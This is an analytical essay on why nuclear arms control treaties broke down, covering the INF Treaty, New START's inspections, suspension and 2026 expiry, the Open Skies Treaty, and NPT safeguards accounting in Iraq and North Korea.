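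John Bolton, who became national security adviser in April 2018, had previously argued that Washington should treat the Russian breach as "an opportunity to withdraw". According to The Diplomat (2018), his dislike of arms control was the simplest explanation for the American exit. It probably explains the timing, but others had already made withdrawal easier. Congress had told the Pentagon to start developing a ground-launched missile, and two administrations had spent more than four years asking Russia to comply.

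Ford, by then an assistant secretary of state, blamed Russia alone. In *The Politics of Arms Control* (Ford 2020), he counts more than 30 meetings with senior Russian officials about the violation since 2013. He says that when he asked critics of the withdrawal what else the United States could have done, they could suggest only more diplomacy. He accuses them of caring more about keeping the United States in the treaty than about whether it restrained Russia.

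The United States had a better answer than the one Ford reports. Stephen Rademaker told Congress that Russia clearly wanted out of the treaty, so the United States should make Russia "pay the political and diplomatic price" of ending it. Washington could have stayed in while placing more missiles on ships and aircraft around Russia, which the treaty allowed. Staying in would not by itself have brought Russia back into compliance, but it would have preserved a legal objection to further deployments while giving up little militarily in Europe.

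A few days after Trump announced the American exit, the Russian arms-control specialist Alexey Arbatov (2018) warned against it in *The Danger of Withdrawing From the INF Treaty*. He argued that experts could have settled the technical disputes fairly quickly if both governments had wanted them to. American inspectors could have visited 9M729 units at short notice and measured the launch tubes or fuel sections, and Russian inspectors could have checked the launchers in Romania. He blamed politics in both countries and expected Russian critics of the treaty to resist any inspection of their missile units. He acknowledged that most of Russia's leaders and experts had doubted the treaty's value for a decade.

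Ford is right that Russia broke the treaty first and never offered to give up the missile, so nobody can know whether such an offer would have kept the Trump administration in the treaty. The violation made the treaty hard to defend in Washington, while China and a change of advisers help to explain why the United States left when it did.

### What more inspection could have changed

If the two sides had extended the inspections past 2001 under the same rules, the Americans at Votkinsk would still have been watching the plant that had assembled the SS-20. The 9M729 came from Novator, a different company in Yekaterinburg. At the final rate of ten short-notice visits a year, of up to 24 hours each, inspectors would have spent at most ten days a year at former missile sites. They could not have visited any new base that was not on the old list.

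Kapustin Yar is the exception. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union had destroyed missiles there while American inspectors watched. Russia later tested the 9M729 there. If the extended rules had let inspectors return, a visit at the right moment might have shown them a mobile launcher, which was the evidence the United States lacked in the first years. But the Russians would have had hours of warning and could have driven the launcher away. They could also have said that it belonged to a legal short-range system, or moved the tests to another range. Continued inspections would have made the deception harder, but inspectors would have needed luck to expose it.

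Different rules would have helped more. The "anytime, anywhere" inspections in the original American proposal might have reached Novator's factory or a suspected base. The treaty could also have required each side to give notice of every cruise missile test on land and share the flight data, or to make naval and ground-launched missiles visibly different. It is fair to blame weak verification, but the weakness was in the rules negotiators wrote in 1987, and continuing inspections after 2001 would not have fixed it.

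Proof might have changed Russia's choice if it had come before the programme was far advanced. In 2009, Moscow could have abandoned the missile or turned it into a naval one without losing much. By the time Russia deployed it, secrecy was no longer the issue, because the United States had been accusing Russia of a violation for more than three years in private and more than two in public. Gottemoeller argued in December 2015 that exposure was keeping Russia from deploying the missile, but if it was, it did so for only one more year.

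The American response was also weak in the way Iklé had feared. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States would make new military investments "irrespective of Russia's decisions to return to compliance". The Congressional Research Service noted that Russia had less reason to give up the missile if the American build-up would go ahead anyway.

Better evidence would have helped most in persuading the NATO allies. As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary general would say only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible assessment", and the allies did not formally endorse the American finding until December. Washington could have shared a photograph or measurement from an inspection without revealing its intelligence sources, and this might have united the allies years earlier and put more pressure on Moscow.

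Earlier proof of the violation could have harmed New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010. In 2014, Senators Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte asked whether the Obama administration had kept quiet about the tests to protect that treaty. Gottemoeller's account suggests a more innocent explanation, that the intelligence was slow and uncertain. But if inspectors had found firm evidence at Kapustin Yar in 2009 or 2010, senators would have had to vote on New START just after learning that Russia was violating the INF Treaty.

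## New START: full inspection, then suspension and expiry

From 2011 to 2020, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases and counted the warheads on missiles ready for use. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the US government still found Russia in full compliance with New START in 2020. The treaty was nevertheless suspended and then expired. Hidden cheating had little to do with this, so the case mostly tests the other explanations.

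### What the treaty limited

New START set three limits for each side:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads
- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in all, whether deployed or not

The last limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large stock of empty launchers that it could fill in a crisis. Both countries met all three limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021).

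START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many a missile carried. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that New START counted the actual warheads on deployed missiles. Bombers still counted as one warhead each, although they could carry many more, because neither side normally kept them loaded.

As under SALT, satellites could do much of the work of checking launchers and bombers, but the warhead limit depended on inspectors.

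### How inspectors counted warheads

The two governments exchanged lists of their weapons twice a year and notified each other of changes in between, such as moving a missile to another base. Every missile and bomber now had its own identifier; previously, only mobile missiles did.

Inspectors then checked the lists. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) describes two types of inspection. Each side could make ten Type One visits a year, to bases with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two visits, to places with only non-deployed ones. A Type One visit to a missile base went roughly as follows under the treaty's protocol:

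1. The inspecting country announced that a team was coming, a little over a day before it landed.
2. After landing, the team named the base it wanted to see. The hosts then had to stop moving missiles out of that base and take the team there.
3. At the base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried.
4. The inspectors chose one missile.
5. The hosts exposed the front of that missile, with a separate cover over each warhead to hide its design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.
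6. If the hosts said that one of the objects was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.
7. The two teams signed a report, which recorded any disagreement for the consultative commission to take up.

The host country had to declare how many warheads each missile carried before inspectors chose one to check. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten. If all ten Type One visits in a year went to missile bases and the inspectors chose missiles at random, they would have about a 65% chance of finding an overloaded one, rising to 88% over two years. If only one missile in twenty were overloaded, the chance would fall to 40% a year. Inspectors were therefore likely to detect a large excess but could miss a small one for some time.

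According to the State Department, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. The maximum was 36 inspections a year, or 324 over nine full years, so both sides had used nearly their whole quota until the pandemic.

### How inspections ended

The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 but kept exchanging data and notifications. Despite nearly a year without inspections, they extended the treaty for five years on 3 February 2021, two days before it was due to expire. The first Trump administration had failed to get a shorter extension, as Defense Daily's *Russia Added 100-Plus Warheads Under New START in Last Year* reported.

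By 2022 the United States wanted to resume inspections. Russia refused in August, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions over the war in Ukraine kept its own inspectors out of the United States. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the State Department replied that "Russia has everything it needs to conduct inspections on U.S. territory", including visas and flight routes. The Bilateral Consultative Commission existed to solve practical problems like this, but Russia postponed the commission's November meeting.

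The United States first accused Russia of violating New START on 31 January 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). A State Department spokesperson quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said that Russia's refusal "prevents the United States from exercising important rights under the treaty". On 21 February, President Putin announced the suspension. He said Russia would not resume its duties unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. He later said Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits.

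Putin also gave a security reason. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russia's bomber bases with drones, and called it a "theatre of the absurd" to ask for inspections of such bases at the same time. The transparency–security trade-off was acute here because the inspecting country was now arming Ukraine against Russia.

The dates do not fit this explanation well, though. Ukrainian drones first struck the bomber base at Engels in December 2022, four months after Russia refused inspections. Ending American inspections also would not stop American satellites from photographing the same bases. Putin's conditions went well beyond the safety of bases, and he seems to have treated the inspections mainly as something he could withhold until Washington changed its policy on Ukraine.

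In March 2023, Russia missed a scheduled data exchange and stopped sending notifications. In June, the United States responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called these steps lawful countermeasures and the Russian suspension "legally invalid". The Washington Times (2023) reported that the department also described the steps as reversible. Iklé would have thought this response too weak, but a stronger one, such as exceeding the limits, would have ended the part of the treaty that still worked.

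The next day, the Biden administration offered to discuss a future arms control framework without conditions (Madhani, 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*). Russia turned the offer down because of American support for Ukraine.

### What Washington could still tell

The State Department's annual reports to Congress on Russian compliance show how much the United States lost when inspections stopped.

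| Year covered | Inspections | American finding on Russia's warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Taking place | Full compliance |
| 2022 | Russia refused them | Probably under 1,550 at the end of the year; any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant |
| 2024 | None | No determination possible; probably close to the limit for much of the year, perhaps slightly over it at times |

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the finding for 2022. In its report for 2024, the State Department (2025) said it was "unable to make a determination" because Russia had been close to the limit in its last declaration and had since stopped providing the required information and access.

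That last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Six months earlier, Russia had declared 1,474, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Changes of this size were normal because the total rose and fell as submarines and missiles went in and out of service. In the year to early 2021, the Russian total had grown by more than 100 without breaking the treaty. From 1,549, routine changes alone could have put Russia over the limit.

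The department never reported a large violation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the department's successive reports after the suspension found that Russia "did not engage in any large-scale activity above the Treaty limits". Even without inspectors, American intelligence still met the standard of detecting militarily significant violations, though it could no longer rule out a small excess. Its estimates relied partly on what inspectors had seen before 2020, so they would probably have become less reliable each year.

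### The offer to keep the limits

The treaty's only extension had been used, so it was due to expire on 5 February 2026 even if both sides complied perfectly. The two governments could still have agreed to observe its limits after that. In September 2025, Putin offered to do this for one year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to bring back inspections. Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", but Moscow said it never received an answer.

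When the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said that Russia was "grossly" violating it. He wanted a better agreement that also covered China. Russia was in fact violating the treaty by denying the United States inspections it had a right to. But Russia had refused them openly, so the United States didn't need sensors or inspectors to detect the violation.

A harder argument to dismiss is that Washington could not have checked whether Russia was keeping to Putin's offer. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, made this point in a podcast discussion with Aaron Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). He thought that if the limits continued without the treaty's definitions or verification, Russia could do more or less what it wanted. A cautious American president could have declined the offer for this reason.

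If verification had been the main obstacle, however, the obvious response to Putin's offer was to accept it on condition that inspectors returned. There is no sign that the administration proposed this. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration let the treaty expire without trying to negotiate a follow-on. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that included China. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, thought that Putin's offer was in America's interest even so. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reported that she told a Senate committee Russia could sprint ahead in adding warheads to its missiles if Washington ignored the offer.

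Difficulty in detecting cheating therefore explains at most a small part of why New START ended. It gave American critics of the treaty another argument in 2025 and 2026, but cheating was hard to detect because Russia had already decided to stop cooperating. That decision, in 2022 and 2023, fits the incompatible-aims explanation best, since it followed from the war in Ukraine. It does not fit perfectly, because Russia apparently stayed at or near the limits through years of open hostility. The positions had reversed by 2025, when Russia was willing to keep the limits without a settlement in Ukraine and the United States, under a new president, was more interested in China.

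### Two blocks out of six

Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control and nonproliferation, argues that the treaty's real flaw was its limited coverage. He divides the nuclear forces of the United States, Russia and China into strategic and theatre (shorter-range) weapons, which makes six blocks. "Only two blocks out of six were captured by treaty," he said, according to RFE/RL. Russia has many more theatre weapons than the United States and was modernising them, and nothing limited China's forces.

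Others add Russia's new weapons to the list. *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times, mentions four. New START covered two, the Sarmat intercontinental missile and the Avangard glide vehicle, which rides on an intercontinental missile. It did not cover the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile or the Poseidon underwater drone. Putin presented these weapons in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences after the United States left the ABM Treaty, so better wording in New START might not have prevented them. Oreshnik was also disputed. Russia calls it an intermediate-range missile, but Lewis thinks it should count as an intercontinental one, and that Russia therefore broke New START by placing it in Belarus. Governments would have to settle a dispute like this by agreeing on definitions, however good their sensors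 were.

China matters most to the American case. In its 2026 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon warns of a "simultaneity problem", the possibility that several adversaries could act together (Averre, 2026, *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). A limit that matched American forces to Russia's alone looks less attractive if the United States also has to deter a growing Chinese arsenal. This is the shifting-power explanation, and it would apply even if Russia had admitted every inspector and declared every warhead correctly.

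The treaty's gaps help explain why American officials lost interest in New START, but they are a weaker argument for letting the limits lapse. The treaty already left out theatre weapons when the United States signed it. Ending it did not close that gap or bring in China, and left all six blocks without limits. Beijing calls three-way arms control "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger than its own. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who once headed the Russian defence ministry's treaty department, told Averre that if China joined, Britain, France, India and Pakistan should too. He also objected to letting Britain inspect Russia's entire arsenal in return for access to a handful of submarines. A treaty with fewer gaps would have been better, but none was on offer in 2026.

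### Since the treaty expired

Lewis and Stein discussed an early report that Trump's envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff had made a handshake agreement with the Russians to keep the limits for six months. American officials denied any such agreement. By late September 2026, there was still no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. This is only mildly reassuring about warheads, because an American submarine could go to sea with more of them on its missiles and Russia would have no inspectors to count them.

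Both countries could increase their forces fairly quickly. The United States has 400 Minuteman III missiles that carry one warhead each but were designed for three. Before the treaty expired, the general in charge of them said his command was ready to add capacity "if directed", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*. The navy had also closed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic-missile submarines, or 56 in all. Russian officials complained during the treaty's life that they could not be sure these changes would last, as The War Zone noted, and Lewis thinks the navy could reverse them fairly easily. Russia could add hundreds of warheads to its deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The Bulletin also reports that the United States, Britain and France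 have decided to enlarge their arsenals.

Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and nothing has replaced it. In October 2026 Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the two countries had no arms control dialogue apart from occasional meetings of officials at UN and other multilateral events (Mironov, *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*, 2026). Officials from the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT met in New York that month but published no results. The United States has also held quiet talks with China about its growing arsenal and an alleged nuclear test in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

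The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added little. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text of the joint declaration, whose four points cover nuclear weapons, UN reform, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. The nuclear point has two sentences, one repeating that nobody can win a nuclear war and the other promising a dialogue. As Hilotin (2026) observed in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, it sets no deadline or format and does not state a treaty as an aim.

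The leaders' remarks around the meeting were slightly more informative. Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons in exchange for a halt to the Chinese build-up, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That may be a small opening, or he may simply have left the demand out of a short statement. Ryabkov said the next day that the meeting could become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three countries, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

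## Open Skies: a treaty that consisted of observation

The Treaty on Open Skies gave its members the right to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph what was below. It limited no weapons, and most of its text sets out procedures for the flights. Under the INF Treaty and New START, inspectors checked promises about missiles and warheads. The main promise in Open Skies was to let the observers in, so members didn't need better sensors to notice when one of them broke it. Even so, the United States and Russia left the treaty within thirteen months of each other.

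### From a rejected offer to 1,500 flights

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed mutual observation flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected them as legalised spying. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989 to test whether Soviet policy had really changed. Open Nuclear Network's *An Open Question* (2022) recounts that, just before signing the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet Union moved or reassigned large numbers of troops and weapons to put them beyond the reach of that treaty's inspectors. This gave the West another reason to want wide access, because observation aircraft could look for those forces anywhere.

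Members signed Open Skies in March 1992, but it took effect only in January 2002, largely because many Russians still saw it as a licence to spy. Sokov (2021), in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, thinks that about 400 trial flights in the meantime helped change minds in Moscow, whose reconnaissance satellite fleet was shrinking.

Each member had a yearly quota of flights that it had to accept, and it could not make more flights than that itself. The treaty text, in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), gives the United States a quota of 42, Russia and Belarus 42 between them, Germany 12 and Portugal 2. No member could use more than half its quota on one other country, so the United States could fly over Russia and Belarus at most 21 times a year. A flight went like this:

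1. The observing country gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival but did not have to reveal its route.
2. It landed with covers over its cameras, and the hosts inspected the aircraft and equipment. The hosts could also insist on supplying the aircraft themselves.
3. The observers handed over a flight plan, which could include any point in the country. The hosts had four hours to accept it or propose changes, for example because of bad weather, but they could not put any place off limits.
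4. The flight could start 24 hours after the observers submitted the plan. They had to finish within 96 hours of arriving.
5. Officials from the host country flew on board and watched the people operating the cameras. Nobody could transmit images from the aircraft.
6. Both sides saw the film sealed and developed, and both could have a copy. Any other member could buy one too.

The cameras had a maximum resolution of 30 cm, so two objects closer together than that would blur into one. According to SWP, a German research institute, this was good enough to tell types of missile, tank and aircraft apart, and it matched the best commercial satellite images. The treaty also allowed infrared scanners and radar, but no member had brought them into use by 2020. BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre, described the flights as a way to watch airfields, missile sites and barracks change over long periods.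 The flights were too slow to follow troops on the move.

Members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2020, according to Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. About a third went over Russia and Belarus, because NATO members had agreed not to fly over one another. The United States flew over Russia and Belarus 181 times, and Russia flew over the United States 77 times.

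The system also kept working in a crisis. Between March and July 2014, as Russia annexed Crimea and war began in eastern Ukraine, Western states made 22 flights over Ukraine and western Russia.

### Kaliningrad and the Georgian border

Kaliningrad is a heavily militarised Russian territory of only about 15,000 square kilometres between Poland and Lithuania. In April 2014 a Polish observation aircraft spent several hours flying some 1,500 km over it, and Russia had to close the local airspace to other traffic. The treaty permitted the flight, because it allowed flights of up to 5,000 km from the airfield that served western Russia and set no separate limit for Kaliningrad. Russia then announced its own limit of 500 km for flights over Kaliningrad.

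SWP considers a 500 km limit on flights over Kaliningrad enough for the treaty's purposes, and the possible camera coverage supports that view. The treaty allowed cameras to cover up to 50 km on each side of the aircraft, so a 500 km flight could in theory photograph more than three times the area of Kaliningrad, though with less detail at the edges and only where clouds allowed. But the treaty did not allow one member to change the rules alone, and other members complained that the limit reduced their view of an important military area.

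The Georgian dispute was harder because it was about sovereignty. Under the treaty, observation flights had to stay at least 10 km from the border of any non-member. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. Neither belonged to the treaty, so from 2010 Russia refused flights within 10 km of them. Most other members regarded both regions as part of Georgia, which was a member, so they rejected the restriction. In 2012 Georgia stopped admitting Russian flights.

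Again, the dispute affected little observation, since cameras could see across a 10 km strip from outside it. But members had to agree by consensus each autumn on who would fly where, and in late 2017 the quarrel between Russia and Georgia blocked agreement. No regular flights took place anywhere in 2018. That December, after Russia and Ukraine clashed in the Kerch Strait, the United States and several European countries made a special flight over Ukraine outside the quotas. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, describes it as a signal of support for Ukraine.

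The United States responded to Russia's restrictions with some of its own. In 2017 it shortened the flights Russia could make over Hawaii and stopped housing Russian crews overnight at two air bases. Russia then let American aircraft use fewer of its airfields. In September 2019 Russia refused part of an American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise, citing air safety.

These disputes show how easily a country can reduce a right to observe without formally revoking it. Observers needed the host's airspace, airfields, fuel and crew lodging, and the host could make any of these harder to get. Retaliation in kind could put pressure on the other side, but it also reduced the openness that the treaty was supposed to provide for everyone.

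### The complaint about targeting

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made a more serious accusation when he announced the American withdrawal in May 2020. He said Russia had "weaponized" the treaty and appeared to be using the images to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision-guided conventional weapons. American officers had worried about this for years. In 2016 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Russia was collecting "incredible foundational intelligence" on American infrastructure, bases and ports.

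Sokov points out that this was the old Soviet objection to Eisenhower's plan. It is also a simple case of the transparency–security trade-off, because a photograph that reassures one reader can give another a target. Members could use the images only for the treaty's purposes, but no inspector could check what a general staff did with its copies.

SWP dismisses the charge of espionage because Americans inspected the Russian cameras and flew on board. Those checks show only that Russia took its pictures legally, and a legal picture of a power station could still help someone plan to attack it. A better answer to the charge is that commercial satellites offered images of similar quality, so ending the flights would have denied Russia little.

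### Why Washington left

The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020 and withdrew on 22 November, less than three weeks after the election that President Trump lost. The treaty required six months' notice, but a state did not have to claim a threat to its supreme interests or give any other reason for leaving. Congress had required by law 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal, and the administration did not give it.

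The United States gave Russian restrictions on flights as its official reason for withdrawing, and its allies agreed that the restrictions were a problem. But the two main ones dated from 2010 and 2014. The State Department raised serious concerns in its public compliance reports but did not formally find Russia in violation until 2018, in the first report that the Trump administration had fully drafted. In February 2020 Russia let the United States, Estonia and Lithuania fly 505 km over Kaliningrad, slightly beyond its own limit.

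Pompeo said that the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. On the Georgian border, Russia would have had to act against its own position on who owned Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Lifting every restriction would still not have resolved the targeting complaint, which was about flights that the United States had allowed. Trenin (2020), in *U.S. Withdrawal From Open Skies Bolsters Case for New Strategic Regime*, called the accusations a useful pretext. That is too dismissive of violations that the allies also recognised, but the restrictions alone do not explain why the United States left when the allies stayed.

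Satellites explain more of the difference. *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (Graef 2020) notes that American sensors could collect data at least as good as the treaty's cameras could, which the administration used as an argument for leaving. If Russia had poorer satellites, the administration could claim without contradiction that the flights were useless to the United States but valuable to Russia.

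The Pentagon, however, had treated the flights as useful. In May 2018 Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote to a senator that the treaty was still in the country's "best interests". He complained that the observation aircraft were so old that the United States had completed only 64% of its planned flights over Russia the year before. The United States made 18 flights over Russia in 2019 and planned the full 21 for 2020. Better satellites meant that it would lose little by leaving the treaty, but that had been true for years while it stayed.

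Domestic support for the treaty had weakened, a decline Sokov traces to well before Trump. From about 2013, Congress used its annual defence bills to restrict funding for the flights and sensor improvements. The Obama administration kept supporting digital cameras, but according to Sokov it did little to defend the treaty politically, and in 2016 it reportedly came close to declaring Russia in violation. Mattis left office at the start of 2019. By that autumn, two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Tom Cotton, had proposed a resolution supporting withdrawal, and the press was reporting that the administration had already decided to leave.

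Sokov also argues more broadly that, since George W. Bush, American governments have preferred freedom for their own forces to limits on Russia's. This argument fits the ABM Treaty much better than Open Skies, which put no limits on American forces. He is more convincing on the narrower point that a treaty requiring regular money and cooperation needs politicians who will defend it, and that Open Skies had too few.

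President Joe Biden's decision not to return supports this. He had condemned the withdrawal as a candidate, but in March 2021 his State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message". In May it told Russia that the United States would stay out. A return would probably have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Sokov says he cannot tell whether the official explanation was genuine or whether Biden wanted to avoid a Senate fight.

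### What the allies wanted to keep

On the day the United States gave notice that it would withdraw, ten NATO members, together with Finland and Sweden, expressed regret and promised to continue with the treaty. They had more to lose than the United States because most of them had few satellites or none. American aircraft had also carried European and Canadian observers on 57 flights. Those aircraft could fly more than 6,000 km, while some European aircraft could fly less than 3,000 km, which was not far enough to observe much of Siberia.

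Even a government with excellent satellites might find an Open Skies photograph useful. Deep Cuts, a group of American, Russian and German experts, explains that governments often cannot share satellite images because they are classified. Open Skies images were unclassified, and the observed country could hardly call them fake, because its own officials had been on board with the observers. Aircraft could also fly below clouds that blocked a satellite's view.

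A great power that improves its own sensors has less need for shared observation, but its allies may need it as much as before. The United States could offer them its intelligence instead, but they would depend on what it chose to share. CSIS's *Storm Clouds Gather Over Open Skies Treaty* warned that a misjudged American response to the disputes might leave Ukraine "dangerously unsighted" before the next Russian build-up.

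### Russia follows

Russia's foreign ministry at first said the treaty was still useful. Two Russian experts pointed out that only 14% of Russian flights had gone over the United States, so Russia would keep most of what it gained from the treaty. In November 2020, however, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov demanded written guarantees that the other members would not pass images of Russia to Washington and would let Russia fly over American bases in Europe. The next month Russia gave them until 1 January to accept these terms in legally binding form. Sixteen European members refused but offered to keep talking.

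Russia's worry about the images had some logic, since the United States could have kept learning about Russia through its allies without opening its own territory. No guarantee could have removed that worry, because the treaty already restricted the images to members and nobody could prove that an ally had not passed on what it learned from them. But Graef concludes that Moscow cared mainly about its status relative to the United States, since American satellites could photograph Russia anyway. Sokov thinks Moscow also wanted the Europeans to take a political stand against the American withdrawal.

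Observation flights involving Russia had effectively stopped before it left the treaty. Graef describes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* how Russia ended its own flights in late 2020 and introduced COVID-19 quarantine rules that practically ruled out foreign ones. Russia formally left on 18 December 2021, about two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The treaty is still in force among 32 countries, and its commission meets every month, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. Twenty-eight of the 32 now belong to NATO, whose members do not fly over one another. The others are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Belarus had relied on Russian aircraft and took no part in flights in 2022. At the end of 2021 the members had not agreed on the quotas for 2022, after Russia refused some members' requests to fly over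 it. Germany had bought a new Open Skies aircraft, which it used outside the treaty in July 2021 to photograph flood damage in western Germany.

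## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: what happens after cheating is found

North Korea, the only country ever to leave the NPT, was cheating, and IAEA inspectors found the evidence within months of their first visit. In Iran, inspectors had measured nearly all of the most dangerous uranium before Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites. Governments therefore knew a good deal about both programmes in time to act, but they had much more trouble deciding what to do.

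### The bargain

The treaty treats its members unequally. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and the treaty lets them keep their weapons. These five promised not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promised never to have nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have built nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts 191 members. This figure includes North Korea, because the other members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid.

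A member can leave the treaty by giving three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council. The treaty does not require it to give back the reactors, material or knowledge it acquired as a member. A country could therefore get close to having a bomb while complying, then leave and build one.

### How inspectors count uranium and plutonium

Safeguards are supposed to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time for other governments to react. A significant quantity is roughly the amount a state would need to make one bomb, including manufacturing losses. For uranium, the IAEA counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, 3–5% of most power-reactor fuel and about 90% of weapons-grade uranium.

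| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within one month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Within three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

The time limits roughly match how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, but seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal. Inspectors could therefore meet the one-month goal and still raise the alarm after the state had finished the parts.

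Inspectors check a plant's books with a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The material balance almost never comes out at exactly zero, because nobody can measure tonnes of material perfectly. Suppose a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the typical error in the balance is 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors want a false alarm in no more than one year in twenty, they have to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it were at least about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Accounting alone is not good enough at such a plant, so inspectors also use cameras and seals and draw up the balance more often. Accounting works much better at an ordinary reactor, where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies.

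### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. During the 1980s, inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings at the same centre, and later at secret plants elsewhere. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

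Safeguards had done some good. Iraq had highly enriched fuel for its research reactors, but for years it left the fuel alone and spent heavily on secret enrichment instead, probably in part because inspectors would have noticed if fuel went missing. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq made a crash plan to take the fuel and build one bomb within months. Saddam Hussein was already facing a war by then, so the risk of being caught no longer deterred him. The war began before his scientists could carry out the plan.

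The IAEA first tightened its existing rules. States had only had to describe a new plant about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under a revised rule, known as modified Code 3.1, they have to do so as soon as they decide to build it. The Additional Protocol of 1997 went further:

- States declare their whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material.
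- Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there.
- They can also visit other places to resolve a question or an inconsistency.
- They can take dust samples, which may reveal enrichment or plutonium work years later.

The host can still cover equipment or restrict routes to protect secrets. No state has to accept the protocol, though more than 140 have. An early result came in 2004, when South Korea's first declaration revealed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years before.

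### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors could check the date by measuring americium, which forms as one plutonium isotope slowly decays. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. Samples from the plant pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste did not match the declared plutonium either, so there had to be more plutonium somewhere. The samples could not show whether the undeclared amount was a few grams or several kilograms.

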